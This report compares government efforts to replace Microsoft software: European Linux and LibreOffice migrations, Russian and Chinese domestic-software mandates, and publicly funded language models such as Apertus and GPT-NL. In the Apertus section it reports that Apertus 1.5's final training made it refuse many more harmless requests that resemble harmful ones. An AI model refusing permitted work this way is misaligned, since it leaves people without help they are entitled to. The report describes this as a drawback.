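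OpenOffice did little better than Wienux. In 2008, Vienna's IT department identified two obstacles, the city's finance and planning system and its electronic records system, both of which required Microsoft Office (Hillenius 2014, *City of Vienna increasingly turns to open source*). By 2014 OpenOffice was on 3,000 computers, but staff actively used it on only 600, or 8% of the number of computers the first study had judged suitable.

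The 2004 study identified which of Vienna's computers could switch to open source, but that is a poor guide to whether anyone will switch. A department that volunteered had to retrain its staff and convert its files, while any gain in bargaining power with Microsoft went to the city as a whole. Open source spread where departments did not have to do this work. In 2014, 454 of the city's 2,000 servers ran Linux, and 17,500 workstations had Firefox.

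### The Foreign Office stood alone

The German Foreign Office began moving to Linux in 2002 and planned to have almost 11,000 computers on it by 2010. It had moved about 2,900 when it decided to return to Microsoft, a decision that became public in early 2011. Michael Groß, its head of IT, said the ministry's leadership chose to go back because no other federal ministry had adopted the same strategy.

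His explanation is plausible, since a ministry shares documents and systems with the rest of the government every day. But it can't be the full explanation, because the Foreign Office was already alone in 2002. After more than eight years it had moved only about a quarter of its computers, so it was still paying for two desktop systems. When asked about the reversal at the time, Schwäbisch Hall's officials saw no reason to follow.

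### The Austrian Armed Forces pay for improvements

The most complete recent migration outside France and northern Germany is that of the Austrian Armed Forces. They assessed the risk of depending on foreign cloud services in 2020 and decided in 2021 to replace their proprietary office software. Staff could switch voluntarily from 2022. Interoperable Europe's *Beyond the Switch* (2025) reports that the forces hired outside developers in 2023 to help with training and prepare a compulsory phase, and that they announced completion in September 2025. The change covered more than 16,000 workstations.

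Interoperable Europe describes the Austrian armed forces' migration as a move away from proprietary software in general. FOSS Force's *Austria Says ‘Auf Wiedersehen’ to Proprietary and ‘Willkommen’ to Open Source* (2025) more precisely describes a change from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice. The forces therefore avoided the hardest part of Munich's project, since programs written for Windows could keep running.

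They also handled missing functions differently from Munich. Where LibreOffice lacked something the military needed, the forces paid developers to add it to the public version. Interoperable Europe says the forces have paid for more than five years of such work, presumably counted in developers' years because the decision is only five years old. Munich had to keep maintaining its own add-on, WollMux, whereas functions added to LibreOffice itself come with its next release, and the project's other developers help to keep them working.

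The old licences cost about €5.61 million a year, or about €350 per workstation. FOSS Force counts all of that as a saving, but this ignores the cost of developers and training. Michael Hillebrand, of the IT directorate, told Austrian radio that the forces' aim was to process data only on their own systems and keep their infrastructure independent, not to save money. There seems to be no independent survey of the soldiers and clerks who use LibreOffice, and the forces have had only a year since the announcement to find out what still goes wrong.

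Austria's economy ministry made a smaller change in 2025, moving its 1,200 staff to Nextcloud in about four months, according to FOSS Force. It kept Microsoft Teams for meetings with outsiders, so it did not have to persuade them to switch.

### Bern asks its suppliers

Bern, the Swiss capital, never left Microsoft, but its city parliament twice made the administration justify staying. In October 2011 parliament sent back a request for 330,165 francs for Microsoft server licences because it wanted proof that the city had seriously considered running more of its servers on Linux. The answer is in the City of Bern's *Microsoft Server-Lizenzierung*.

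Officials found that 229 of the city's 343 applications ran entirely on clerks' own computers and did not matter for servers. They then wrote to 51 suppliers, mostly of the applications they thought easiest to move. Of the 45 that replied, eight said their product could run on Linux and 37 said it could not. The share of all the city's server software that could run on Linux was probably even lower, because the survey left out Microsoft's own products and most applications that used Microsoft's database.

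The best candidate among the eight was SAP, which handles business administration and ran on 18 servers. Moving it would have cost about 511,000 francs up front and 114,000 a year. The yearly figure included 82,500 francs for an Oracle database, since Microsoft's database did not run on Linux at the time. By then the price of the Microsoft licences for all the city's servers had fallen to 299,504 francs. Bern would have paid more to move one application than to license all its servers, and it would have taken on another American supplier. The executive said that Linux would turn a monopoly into a duopoly at a higher price.

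The executive wanted its licences approved, so it had little reason to look hard for alternatives. Still, the survey asked the suppliers who would have had to do the work, and such surveys are rare. The survey concerned servers, though people could easily mistake it for evidence about office desktops.

In 2015 Bern's city parliament asked for a strategy to replace Microsoft's software and Citrix's, the latter of which displays programs from a central server on clerks' screens. In 2016, at the executive's request, it softened this to an analysis of what open source could do. The city's *Potenzialanalyse Open Source Software (POTOSS)*, dated April 2019, reports on five trials that the city ran with Adfinis SyGroup, a firm that had won the contract in an open tender.

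The trial of a Linux desktop started with the 30 programs installed on every city computer. The team found open-source alternatives to 20 of them and judged eight usable, with restrictions. LibreOffice was good enough for most users if they did not exchange documents. Repeated editing in both suites spoiled the formatting, and someone had to repair it by hand. Of the specialist applications with five or more users, half worked on the Linux desktop, some imperfectly. The other half failed or could not run in a test.

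Open-Xchange, the mail system that Schleswig-Holstein later chose, did better. The experts considered its core functions workable but advised against it because staff could not send messages on someone else's behalf and suppliers did not guarantee support for phones, meeting rooms or call centres. Adfinis would have had more work if the city had switched, which makes its negative advice more credible.

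The administration estimated the one-time cost of everything it had tested at 4.1 million francs and expected running costs to rise by about 511,000 francs a year. User training was the largest one-time item, at 1.8 million francs. That looks high compared with the French gendarmerie, which gave no training for Linux, and Schwäbisch Hall, which left training out of its comparison because new Microsoft products would have required it too.

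The rise in running costs is harder to dismiss. For the desktop trial, the city assumed that about 500 computers would switch. Their Windows and Office licences came to about 70,000 francs a year, while running a second desktop system would have cost 413,000. A second system is expensive to run even if few people use it. Small migrations therefore tend to look like poor value, and larger ones are hard to start while half the specialist applications don't work.

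About two thirds of Bern's fixed workplaces already had thin clients running Linux. These simple machines display programs that run on a server, and the programs clerks saw were still mostly Microsoft's, so counting operating systems can be as misleading a measure of migration as counting installed copies of OpenOffice.

Bern's executive rejected a full switch but adopted three measures. New specialist applications should depend as little as possible on one platform, programs written for the city should be open source, and the city should gradually adopt open document formats. The first measure makes sense given what the suppliers had said, since a city can most easily demand a browser version when it is about to buy a new program. The supplier of Bern's system for parliamentary business was already developing a browser version.

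Suppliers were still giving the same reason elsewhere years later. According to City of Karlsruhe minutes, an IT official told a council committee that the city had no workable alternative to Windows because its specialist applications did not support Linux at all.

### What researchers tie to success

Two comparative studies tried to explain such outcomes. One looked at Munich, Vienna, Schwäbisch Hall and Treuchtlingen, a Bavarian town of 13,000 that had also decided on Linux in 2001. All four had chosen to leave Windows, so the study could not show how cities that try to leave differ from those that don't. It was meant to produce theories for larger studies to test. Its main findings were that cities moved chiefly to keep control of their own IT, and that moving could lead them to reorganise in ways they hadn't planned. Munich's attempt to take IT away from its departments fits the second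 finding.

A migration's status after five or six years is a weak guide to whether it will last. When the researchers collected their data, the two small towns had finished, Munich had moved three of 17 departments, and Vienna had about 500 computers fully on open source. These results seemed to show that compulsory migrations succeed and voluntary ones do not, but Munich, which also made the change compulsory, later went back.

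*Lessons Learned from the Adoption of Open Source Software* (Fitzgerald, Kesan and colleagues, 2012) compares management decisions at five public bodies: an Irish hospital, an Italian consortium for IT support, the Italian Chamber of Deputies, the state of Massachusetts, and a technology unit in the Spanish region of Extremadura, which had its own version of Linux developed for the project. It links success to a manager who champions the change, training that suits each job and continues after the launch, and small local firms that can provide support. Letting staff try the software at home also helped.

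The researchers found that people resisted compulsory use, and resisted more when some colleagues could keep the old program, because they saw those colleagues as privileged. Microsoft Office spread through Munich's departments in a similar way. The researchers therefore advise against exemptions for senior staff. The Austrian forces let people volunteer first and then made the change compulsory for everyone, which may work better.

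Fitzgerald and colleagues do not name the programs or say how each of the five projects turned out, so readers can't check whether a factor was present in the successes and missing in the failures. Their advice is sensible and agrees with what happened in several other cases, but it is based on their judgement of five projects they knew well.

### Counting the outcomes

The table counts a migration as kept if the administration was still using the new software at the last report, as shrunk if use declined without a formal return to the old software, and as reversed if the administration decided to go back. It includes the French and German cases described earlier.

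| Administration | Extent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating system, usually with the office suite** | | |
| French gendarmerie | About 78,900 computers | Kept |
| Schwäbisch Hall | About 500 computers | Kept, as of 2022 |
| Fontaine, France | About 60 of 600 computers | Kept |
| Vienna | About 1,000 of 32,000 computers in 2009 | Shrunk |
| Munich | About 18,500 computers | Reversed |
| German Foreign Office | About 2,900 of 11,000 computers | Reversed |
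| Treuchtlingen | The whole town hall | Unknown |
| **Office suite, with Windows staying** | | |
| French tax administration | 95,000 staff | Kept |
| Austrian Armed Forces | Over 16,000 workstations | Kept |
| Schleswig-Holstein | Up to 24,000 workstations | Kept so far |

Of the seven administrations that changed the operating system, three kept the change, two reversed it and one let it shrink. All three that replaced only the office suite have kept the new one. An office suite is easier to replace because specialist applications can go on running on Windows, but this comparison overstates how well such changes last. Schleswig-Holstein and the Austrian forces began their main rollouts in the last five years and have not yet had to replace the new system or defend it to a new government. Munich and Vienna also changed their office suites, and neither change lasted on a significant scale.

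Counting computers gives a different result. Almost four fifths of the Linux computers in the table are still in use, nearly all of them in the gendarmerie. Without the gendarmerie, the share is below 3%.

This section omits several administrations, including Extremadura and Valencia's regional government, because too little is known about what became of their migrations. Valencia had 120,000 installations of an open-source office suite, but that figure alone does not establish that its officials use it, because Vienna had five installations for every computer on which staff actively used the program.

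It is unclear whether Treuchtlingen's migration lasted. The town had finished it by the time of the four-city study, but in 2022 the magazine c't called Schwäbisch Hall the only German city that mainly used open-source software. Either Treuchtlingen had switched back with little notice, or it was still using Linux and c't had missed it. The magazine's description also excludes Böblingen, Isernhagen and Bad Mergentheim, which had at least partly followed Schwäbisch Hall's example by 2011.

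Three of the six operating-system cases with a known outcome lasted, but these four towns could change that result. If all four kept Linux, seven out of ten lasted, and if all four gave it up, three did. The second is more likely if c't was right, but a small town can run Linux for years without press coverage.

Failed migrations often go unreported because officials have no reason to advertise them, and Vienna withheld a study that it had promised to publish. Migrations that last also go unreported because they produce no news. In July 2025 Karlsruhe's administration recommended buying Microsoft licences and wrote that public bodies had hardly any promising approaches to open source to show (City of Karlsruhe, 2025). Yet Schwäbisch Hall, in the same German state, had been running its town hall on Linux for 19 years at the last report.

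## Russia and China: replacement by order

None of the towns that tried Linux bought enough software to make suppliers write programs for it. Russia and China have tried to solve this problem by ordering ministries, state companies and operators of vital services to use domestic software by a fixed date. The software does not have to be open source. Most of the replacement operating systems are versions of Linux, but companies sell them under paid licences.

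### Russia's decree and its moving deadlines

Since the start of 2016, well before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its government departments have had to prefer software from an official register of Russian products. Fortune (2016) reported that spring that Vladimir Putin wanted state-owned companies to do the same. A 2017 law defined critical information infrastructure as computer systems in fields such as energy and transport whose failure would seriously harm the public, the economy or defence.

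Putin signed Decree 166 on 30 March 2022, five weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. It immediately required state companies to get permission before buying foreign software for critical systems, and it banned both state companies and government bodies from using foreign software in those systems from 1 January 2025. The law firm DLA Piper noted in *Sweeping New Rules for Foreign Software and Technology in Official Procurement* (April 2022) that the rules covered more than software sold on its own, and that it was unclear how the government would carry them out. Western sanctions were meanwhile cutting off supplies of foreign software, as the advisory firm B1 describes in *Software localization drivers* (2024).

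Other deadlines came before and after the one in the decree. Clifford Chance's *Postponement of the Transition of Critical Infrastructure to Russian Equipment* (2020) covers an earlier postponement. *Russian Companies Must Switch to Domestic Software by 2028* (2025), on the Russian news site www1.ru, covers the latest schedule, as does an article the site published the day before.

| Rule | What had to change | Deadline |
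|---|---|---|
| Plans before November 2020 | Software, then hardware, in critical infrastructure | 2021 and 2022 |
| Draft of November 2020 | The same | 2024 and 2025 |
| Decree 166, 2022 | Software in critical systems of government bodies and state companies | January 2025, or January 2026 for databases |
| Schedule of 2025 | Software of all critical infrastructure operators | 2028, with extensions to December 2030 |

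The two articles disagree on whether the 2028 deadline falls in January or November. The rules also cover different organisations, so the last deadline is not simply a seven-year extension of the first. Even so, an operator that has done nothing since 2020 has lost little.

Many operators waited to switch. www1.ru's *Russian State-Owned Companies Struggle to Comply with Presidential Decree* (2024), published a month before the 2025 deadline, cites estimates that only 15–20% of critical infrastructure operators would meet it, and that operators had found no domestic replacement for about 40% of their foreign software and security tools. By September 2025 operators had still not completed the switch, according to www1.ru (2025). New legislation then made the state, instead of operators, responsible for deciding which systems count as significant. Until then, an operator could escape the ban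 by rating its own systems as unimportant.

The decree also lacked effective penalties. In November 2025 Maksut Shadaev, the digital minister, was still discussing fines with other departments and the industry. He told www1.ru that the industry had rejected a tax on foreign software and that the ministry now wanted an "element of coercion".

### Astra Linux, and the Windows that remains

Astra Linux, which began as a system for the Russian military and security services, has gained the most from these rules. Its maker, Astra Group, listed its shares in Moscow in 2023 and reported that revenue rose from 5.4 billion roubles in 2022 to 17.2 billion in 2024. CNews (2026), a Russian IT news site, ranked Astra first among Russian operating systems. Revenue measures sales, though, and staff may not use every copy sold. In Vienna, far more copies of OpenOffice were installed than staff used.

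Some Russian organisations have replaced much of their Microsoft software. CNews' *Госкорпорация, отвечающая за воздушное движение в России, мощно избавилась от софта Microsoft* (2026) reports that the state corporation for air traffic control replaced Windows, Microsoft's directory and its virtualisation software with products from Red Soft, another Russian Linux company, whereas Schleswig-Holstein is still replacing its directory. But the CNews report appeared a year and a half after the decree's deadline. CNews' *Astra Server Core заменит ключевые серверные функции Microsoft в корпоративной ИТ-инфраструктуре* (2026) reports that Astra began selling a combined replacement for the main Microsoft server functions only in November 2026.

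Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in March 2022, but installed copies of Windows kept working, so offices could continue to use them. An office that still uses Windows may have an old licence, a copy imported through a third country or no valid licence. There is no reliable count of how many offices fall into each group. The Russian government considered waiving penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions, which suggests that officials expected such use to be common. Free unlicensed copies of Windows also give offices less reason to pay for a Russian system.

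### Why Red Flag Linux failed

Unlicensed copies of Windows had already hurt an earlier Chinese alternative, Red Flag Linux, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences around 2000 with backing from state-linked investors. The government encouraged offices to use it but did not compel them to switch. Unlicensed Windows was nearly free and ran the programs people needed, so Red Flag's low price gave it little advantage. Because Red Flag had few users, software companies had little reason to write programs for it, which left users with few programs to run. The company closed in February 2014 after failing to pay its staff for months.

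Bad management and a dispute over state funding also contributed, so weak demand alone doesn't explain the failure. But the company's official sponsorship, without committed buyers, did not attract enough software.

### Kylin, UOS and the order of 2022

Two newer systems, Kylin and UOS, have had much stronger backing. Kylin began at a military university and now belongs to the state-owned group China Electronics. UOS comes from Tongxin, also called UnionTech. Both systems use Linux, and their makers sell them to ministries and state companies through a procurement programme that officials call xinchuang.

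The best-known order is Document 79, which the agency in charge of China's central state-owned companies issued in 2022. *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024) reports that it requires state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. *China wants to rid itself of Western tech by 2027* (Tom's Hardware) adds that companies must report their progress every quarter. People familiar with the matter told Lin that officials showed the document to senior executives but did not let them make copies. The public version, which CSET has translated, does not mention removing foreign software, so the 2027 deadline rests on reporting from unnamed sources.

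Adoption is easier to measure on servers than on desktops. In its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), Kylinsec, a separate company from Kylin, cites an industry alliance's estimate that domestic systems held 35% of China's server market. It also forecasts 65% within three years, but the forecast comes from an industry that would profit from it. Kylinsec concedes that Windows and macOS still have a large share of personal and office computers. MEXC's *China Electronics Integrates AI in Latest Operating System to Bolster Self-Sufficiency* puts Windows at 81% of the Chinese market. MEXC is a cryptocurrency exchange and a weak source, and the figure includes homes and private firms, so it is poor evidence of what ministries use.

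Evidence from ministries is more indirect. In August 2026 the Ministry of State Security told some state-linked bodies to uninstall a government edition of Windows 10, according to Bloomberg's *China removes Microsoft Windows at state users ahead of plan* (2026). A joint venture between Microsoft and a state-owned company made this edition, adding Chinese security features and switching off some functions. It was due to retire in February 2027, and the early order surprised some agency staff. So four years after Document 79, parts of the Chinese state still used Windows, and the security ministry could order them to remove it at short notice.

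### What guaranteed demand does

An order mainly affects the companies that write specialist applications. In Munich, suppliers lost little by refusing to support Linux, because clerks who needed their programs kept a Windows computer. If a state bans Windows and enforces the ban, a supplier that refuses loses the customer.

A supplier will then keep a second version of its program if

customers who must switch × yearly revenue from each > yearly cost of the second version

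Suppose the second version costs €200,000 a year and each customer pays €20,000. The supplier then needs more than ten customers to make a profit. Munich was one customer, while a government order covering every ministry and state company may bring hundreds.

The Chinese figures fit this explanation. According to Ifeng's *7年增长16倍！国产操作系统适配软件突破500万* (2026), the number of software adaptations for Kylin, UOS and other domestic operating systems rose from under 300,000 in 2019 to over 5 million in August 2026. About 28% are for specialized fields, including government approvals and medical imaging, which is where European migrations had the most trouble. The article attributes the growth to state purchasing and to better conversion tools that cut the time to move a typical program from over a month to a few days.

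The number of adaptations overstates the number of different programs. Growth has also slowed by the article's own figures, although the article says it has not. The total rose by 1.5 million in the first half of 2024 and by another 1.5 million over the next two years. In Russia, too, suppliers keep joining. In December 2026 CNews' *Экосистема Ready For Astra пополнилась новыми версиями ПО и линейками оборудования* (2026) reported that Astra's compatibility programme had gained new versions of engineering software and more hardware.

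Chinese suppliers have also avoided Munich's mistake of maintaining a system alone. Kylinsec builds its system on openEuler, an open-source Linux version that many Chinese companies develop together. Suppliers can do most of their compatibility work once, in the shared code, and Kylinsec then adapts the result for customers such as power companies.

Replacing Microsoft software reduces dependence on the company, but Russian and Chinese systems still rely on the Linux kernel, which an international group of developers maintains. In October 2024 the group removed several Russians from its list of maintainers because of sanctions. Russian companies can still use and change the code, but they have less say in what goes into the official version.

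### Captive customers and weak products

Guaranteeing a buyer for software does not ensure that it works well. Ifeng acknowledges that industrial simulation and large design programs still work less well on Chinese systems than on Windows. These programs have few users and take years to develop, so even guaranteed sales may not justify rewriting them. The French gendarmerie has the same difficulty with forensic tools.

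Russia has had to regulate quality directly. Since September 2026, office software has had to meet a compatibility requirement to stay on the official register. Later deadlines run from January 2027 for databases and server software to January 2028 for industrial programs, according to the law firm Pepeliaev Group. The register was more than ten years old by September 2026, and being on it evidently did not guarantee that a product worked with the others.

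Government orders to replace foreign software do not ensure financially healthy suppliers either. Kylinsec's revenue grew by 8% in 2025 to 310 million yuan, but it lost 58 million, partly because it expected more customers not to pay what they owed. China National Software, Kylin's parent company, reports in its *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026) that sales of basic software, mainly Kylin, rose by 13% to 1.63 billion yuan. The whole group still lost 41 million yuan, after losing 413 million the year before. Some of the group's trouble comes from its other business, custom systems for government, so the group's loss does not show that Kylin itself loses money.

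Orders therefore solve much of the specialist-application problem for common administrative work, if suppliers believe the deadline will hold. Russia's repeated postponements give them a reason to wait. A ban also does not convert an office's old macros or train its clerks, and with every year of exceptions, offices must run both systems for another year. Neither government appears to have published the full cost of its programme or an independent survey of staff, so it is impossible to compare them with Munich on those points.

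Organisations with more freedom to choose may provide a better test of quality. CNews' *Рынок готовится к новой волне импортозамещения операционных систем* (2026) predicts that the next Russian demand for domestic operating systems will come from the regions, industry and private companies, which treat switching as a business project and consider compatibility and migration time.

### The same orders reach AI

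China has applied this method to AI chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their purchase, according to the story as carried by Free Malaysia Today (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Officials would review more advanced projects individually, according to investingLive (2025). Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, but the trade monitor Global Trade Alert lists the rule as in force (*China*, 2025).

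*China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, a newsletter article, argues that American export limits spurred China's chip industry instead of holding it back. The timing of Beijing's rule supports part of this, because it came shortly after Washington loosened its restrictions. But the limits also left Chinese companies with fewer good chips, and nobody can observe how fast the industry would have grown without them.

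Supply limits chips much more than operating systems. Kylin can copy its system onto another million computers at almost no cost, while Huawei has to manufacture each chip in a factory that lacks some of the best foreign equipment. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and output has probably grown since. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the same month that its chips were a generation behind American ones and that the company made up for this by linking many together.

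Weaker chips also add more expense than a weaker word processor does. A clerk can still finish a letter in an awkward program, but a data centre with slower chips needs more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work. In DigiChina's *Forum* on China's latest five-year plan, the analyst Kendra Schaefer finds that export controls are pushing officials to use existing computing power more efficiently, partly by pooling it in a national network.

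Private companies have more choice, and some still buy abroad. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, Bloomberg reports. Government offices can buy an almost entirely domestic alternative. Kylinsec sells a machine that combines Chinese servers and AI chips with its own operating system and a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight models foreign governments can also download. Kylinsec offers the machine to government bodies, schools, hospitals and banks, but has not published sales figures.

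Russia has its own AI models but no comparable chips. Its best-known models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled Sberbank, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex. Both companies need foreign hardware, which sanctions make harder to get. The software register now has special requirements for AI products, according to Pepeliaev Group, but a model labeled Russian can still be based on a foreign one. Yandex said in 2025 that it had started training its larger YandexGPT 5 model from the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model. This saved computing power, and Yandex can keep using the model whatever happens in China, but its next one may again depend on what a Chinese company releases.

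### What democracies can copy

Democratic governments also order the removal of software they consider dangerous. In 2017 the United States told its federal agencies to remove products by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Agencies could choose from many other antivirus programs, and few specialist applications depended on Kaspersky's. Windows is much harder to ban because so many applications depend on it.

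A general rule in favour of national suppliers would meet legal obstacles in the European Union and the United States. Unlike Russia and China, both belong to the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which opens many large government contracts to companies from other members. The agreement has security exceptions, but a government would have trouble defending their use for every office program. Such a government also could not easily impose a secret order like Document 79 on companies that can go to court.

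A government can specify in a tender how software must work, for example that it run in a browser or on Linux and save files in an open format. Microsoft and a small local firm would face the same rule. Bern already has a similar rule, but it is a single city. If all the German states adopted the same requirement, suppliers would have a reason to comply without any ban on foreign products.

Getting the states to agree on a requirement would be harder than writing it, and suppliers would also have to believe it would survive the next election. Russia's deadlines slipped without a change of government, so political continuity alone does not make a deadline credible. Joint contracts with minimum purchases would give suppliers a stronger reason to invest, because a government that changed its mind would still have to pay.

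## Models trained with public money: Switzerland, the Netherlands and the EU

Unlike Yandex, which started from a Chinese model, three publicly funded European projects chose to train language models from scratch, partly so that officials could know what went into them. Apertus, the Swiss model, is the furthest along. Two federal technology institutes, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, followed by the improved Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. The Dutch GPT-NL reached its first test users in 2026. OpenEuroLLM, the EU-funded project, had trained only small experimental models by March 2026.

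### What went into Apertus

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the larger model's main training run took about 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on up to 4,096 chips of the Alps supercomputer. They estimate that it used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

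The cost of this is hard to estimate because CSCS granted the team time on a machine the state already owned. At an assumed rental price of €2 per GPU hour, 6 million hours would cost €12 million. Salaries, failed runs and the smaller model would add to that.

The Swiss team's rules for training data were unusually strict. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and people who assemble training data usually follow the file as it stood on the day of the crawl. The Swiss team also applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to older text, so if a newspaper opted out in 2024, the team removed its articles from 2019 too. It also removed personal information and toxic text, and used only program code with permissive licences.

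To stop the model from reciting its sources, the team changed what it learned from. A language model normally learns by predicting every next token in a text. Apertus used a "goldfish" method that leaves out about one token in 50:

loss = −(1 ÷ number of counted tokens) × sum of log P(token | tokens before it), over the counted tokens

Skipped tokens add nothing to the loss that training lowers. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether the method skips it, so a repeated passage always has the same gaps. To test the method, the researchers planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times. Apertus reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 came out nearly word for word, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web has many copies of these works with slightly different line breaks, so the method skipped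 different tokens in different copies.

The team published the weights, intermediate versions, training code and the scripts that rebuild the data, so Apertus is fully open and not just open-weight.

The Swiss still depend on foreign suppliers for much of the hardware and software behind the model. The Alps supercomputer runs on 10,752 chips from Nvidia, an American company. The training code extends Nvidia's own, and the tool that splits text into tokens comes from the French company Mistral. A fault in Nvidia's driver made the training speed unpredictable until the engineers switched off the feature responsible.

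### How it compares

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first Apertus only with other open models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 69.6%, against 87.5% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 of the same size. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI firm in the canton of Ticino, told Ibrahim (2026) for *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. His firm uses Apertus extensively, so he had little reason to understate its quality.

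The table uses results from *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which compares the old and new versions with other open models. The figures are percentages, and all the models answered with extended reasoning switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.0, 70B | Apertus 1.5, 70B | OLMo 3.1, 32B | Llama 3.3, 70B | Qwen3.5, 27B | Gemma 4, 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
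| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

Apertus 1.5, the second version, improved a great deal with modest extra training. The team trained the first model on another 2 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the original amount, and then used newer methods to teach it to reason and follow instructions. The new version also accepts images and audio and can take in four times as much text at once. However, the final training stages made it refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is a drawback for office use.

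But Apertus 1.5 still trails Llama 3.3, which Meta released 19 months earlier, in December 2024, on all five tests. EPFL's Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT firm ti&m that fully open models are a few months behind open-weight ones, which are a few months behind the frontier. Apertus is further behind than that, though his estimate may be true of the best fully open models. With extended reasoning switched on, Apertus 1.5 solved 28% of the problems from the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. OLMo 3.1, an American model whose makers also publish their training data, solved 80% with less than half the parameters.

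Openness therefore can't account for the whole gap. The stricter data rules probably contributed, and so did the short schedule. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they adjusted the larger model too little at each training step, and write that they had no time to work out the right setting. A company with more chips could have run experiments to find it before training.

Although Apertus is a Swiss national model, its larger version scored lower than Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on a test of knowledge about Switzerland that Apertus's own developers wrote. Both of those models are less than half its size. Apertus compares much better in translation. On Swiss government texts, its 8-billion-parameter version came within 0.6 points of Gemma 4 in all twelve translation directions between English, German, French and Italian, with about a quarter of Gemma's parameters.

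The first Apertus also translated between German and all six written forms of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, better than Llama 3.3 did. Apertus is claimed to cover 1,800 languages, but the conversational version was trained on 149 and the tests included 94. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* calls the 1,800 claim misleading and points to errors in Italian and Romansh.

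### Who uses Apertus

Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, but downloads are weak evidence of use. Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs its user community, told Ibrahim he knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 adapted versions.

The best-documented government user of Apertus is the canton of Ticino, which chose it to translate administrative documents. According to CSCS (2026), a version adapted for the canton has powered an in-house service since around March 2026, so clerks can translate sensitive papers without sending them to a commercial provider. The migration office gains the most, because it handles personal documents in many languages. Neither CSCS nor Ibrahim reports how many clerks use the service or how much they translate with it.

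Other public use is more tentative. Jaggi said that the Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich were running pilots, and gave a version of ZüriCityGPT, a tool that answers residents' questions, as the Zurich example. Ibrahim describes ZüriCityGPT as the product of a private agency, Liip, which tested Apertus in it but has not used the model for any client. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip said that Apertus 1.5 gives more useful answers and declines more often when it lacks information. But it still falls short on Liip's most important criterion, that the sources support every part of an answer. One wrong answer, about Zurich's population, was partly due to the search software, which had picked an outdated source.

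Outside government, journalists at the Basel news site Bajour use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. AI Singapore built one of its models for Southeast Asian languages on Apertus, because its researchers need to know exactly what data a model learned from. EPFL used it for a medical project, and the University of Göttingen uses it in its own applications. CSCS now offers Apertus 1.5 as a service to Swiss academics.

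Apertus looks like a useful research tool with a few public customers. This leaves its developers with much less evidence than commercial companies have about how ordinary people use their models. In September 2026 the team agreed with Proton, a Swiss company with its own AI assistant, to receive feedback that Proton's users volunteer, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

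### Who pays for the next Apertus

Apertus is free to use, so it brings in no licence income. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that CSCS has supported the model with more than 10 million GPU hours. The ETH Board, which oversees the two federal institutes, also contributes. The next version therefore depends on these public bodies giving it computing time that other scientists also want. Lavrovsky acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about what share Apertus should get.

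Jaggi planned two releases a year, with an update in the summer and a completely new model in late 2026. The summer update arrived, but the new model, Apertus 2.0, is now on the official roadmap for 2027. Public AI, which offers Apertus to users abroad, promises it "in months, not years" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). A delay of a few months is not unusual for a public project, but that is also about how far behind the frontier Jaggi thinks open-weight models are.

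### GPT-NL asks for permission

The Dutch project, GPT-NL, started with a stricter view of which data it could lawfully use. The Swiss team used public text unless the owner had objected, while the GPT-NL team uses only text that is out of copyright or that the owner has explicitly permitted it to use. The team consists of the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) announced the project that November as necessary for digital sovereignty, and the economics ministry provided €13.5 million.

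Getting permission to use data took time, and training began only in June 2025, about 19 months after GPT-NL was announced, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). By then the team had agreements with the Dutch central bank and the Utrecht archive, and that summer it added the country's news publishers. Silicon Canals reports that the publishers will receive compensation when GPT-NL is released. This could make GPT-NL more expensive to maintain than Apertus, whose developers owe no payment to the websites used to train it.

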